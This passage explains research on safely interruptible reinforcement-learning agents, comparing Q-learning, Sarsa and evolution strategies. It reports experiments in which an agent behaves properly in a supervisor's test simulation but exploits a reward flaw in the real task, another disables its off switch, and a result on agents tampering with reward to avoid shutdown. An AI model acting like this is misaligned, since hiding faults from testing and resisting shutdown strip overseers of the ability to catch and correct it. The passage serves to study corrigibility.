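With Q-learning, the robot values being outside according to the best action available there, which is carrying boxes. With Sarsa, it bases that value on what actually happened, including the forced shutdowns. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and Sarsa isn't. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if its update uses the action the robot would have chosen instead of the one the operator imposed.

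The proof requires a finite set of situations, each reachable from every other, and a learner that keeps trying every action in all of them. Some interruptions must therefore fail to take effect during learning, though less and less often. The most important assumption is that the operator has specified the right reward, so an interruption contains nothing the robot needs to learn. If she intervenes because the reward is wrong, a robot that doesn't learn from her interventions will repeat the mistake when she isn't there.

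Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, show that the result doesn't extend to learners that simply maximise the reward they receive. In one of their experiments, an agent can do a task properly or exploit a flaw that earns more reward. If it chooses the real task, a supervisor first tests it in a simulation and aborts the task if it exploits the flaw there. An agent trained with Q-learning tried to exploit the flaw everywhere, so the supervisor always caught it. An evolution strategy, which varies the agent's behaviour and keeps what earns the most, produced an agent that behaved properly in the simulation and exploited the flaw in the real task. Each method gave the same result in all 100 training runs. The Q-learning agent earned less, but Langlois and Everitt consider it arguably preferable because its fault was obvious to the supervisor.

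*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives a more general negative result for agents that only maximise expected reward. The agents can either shut down for a reward of 0 or tamper with their reward so that it stays above twice its normal maximum.

Ignoring interference also has a drawback. In another of Langlois and Everitt's tests, a robot could drink a bottle of whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves would be random. The robot trained with Q-learning left its off switch alone but drank the whisky, because it ignored both the supervisor's interruptions and the drunken moves. The robot trained with the evolution strategy took both into account, so it avoided the whisky but disabled the off switch. To get both behaviors right, the designers would have to decide in advance which kinds of interference the robot should learn from.
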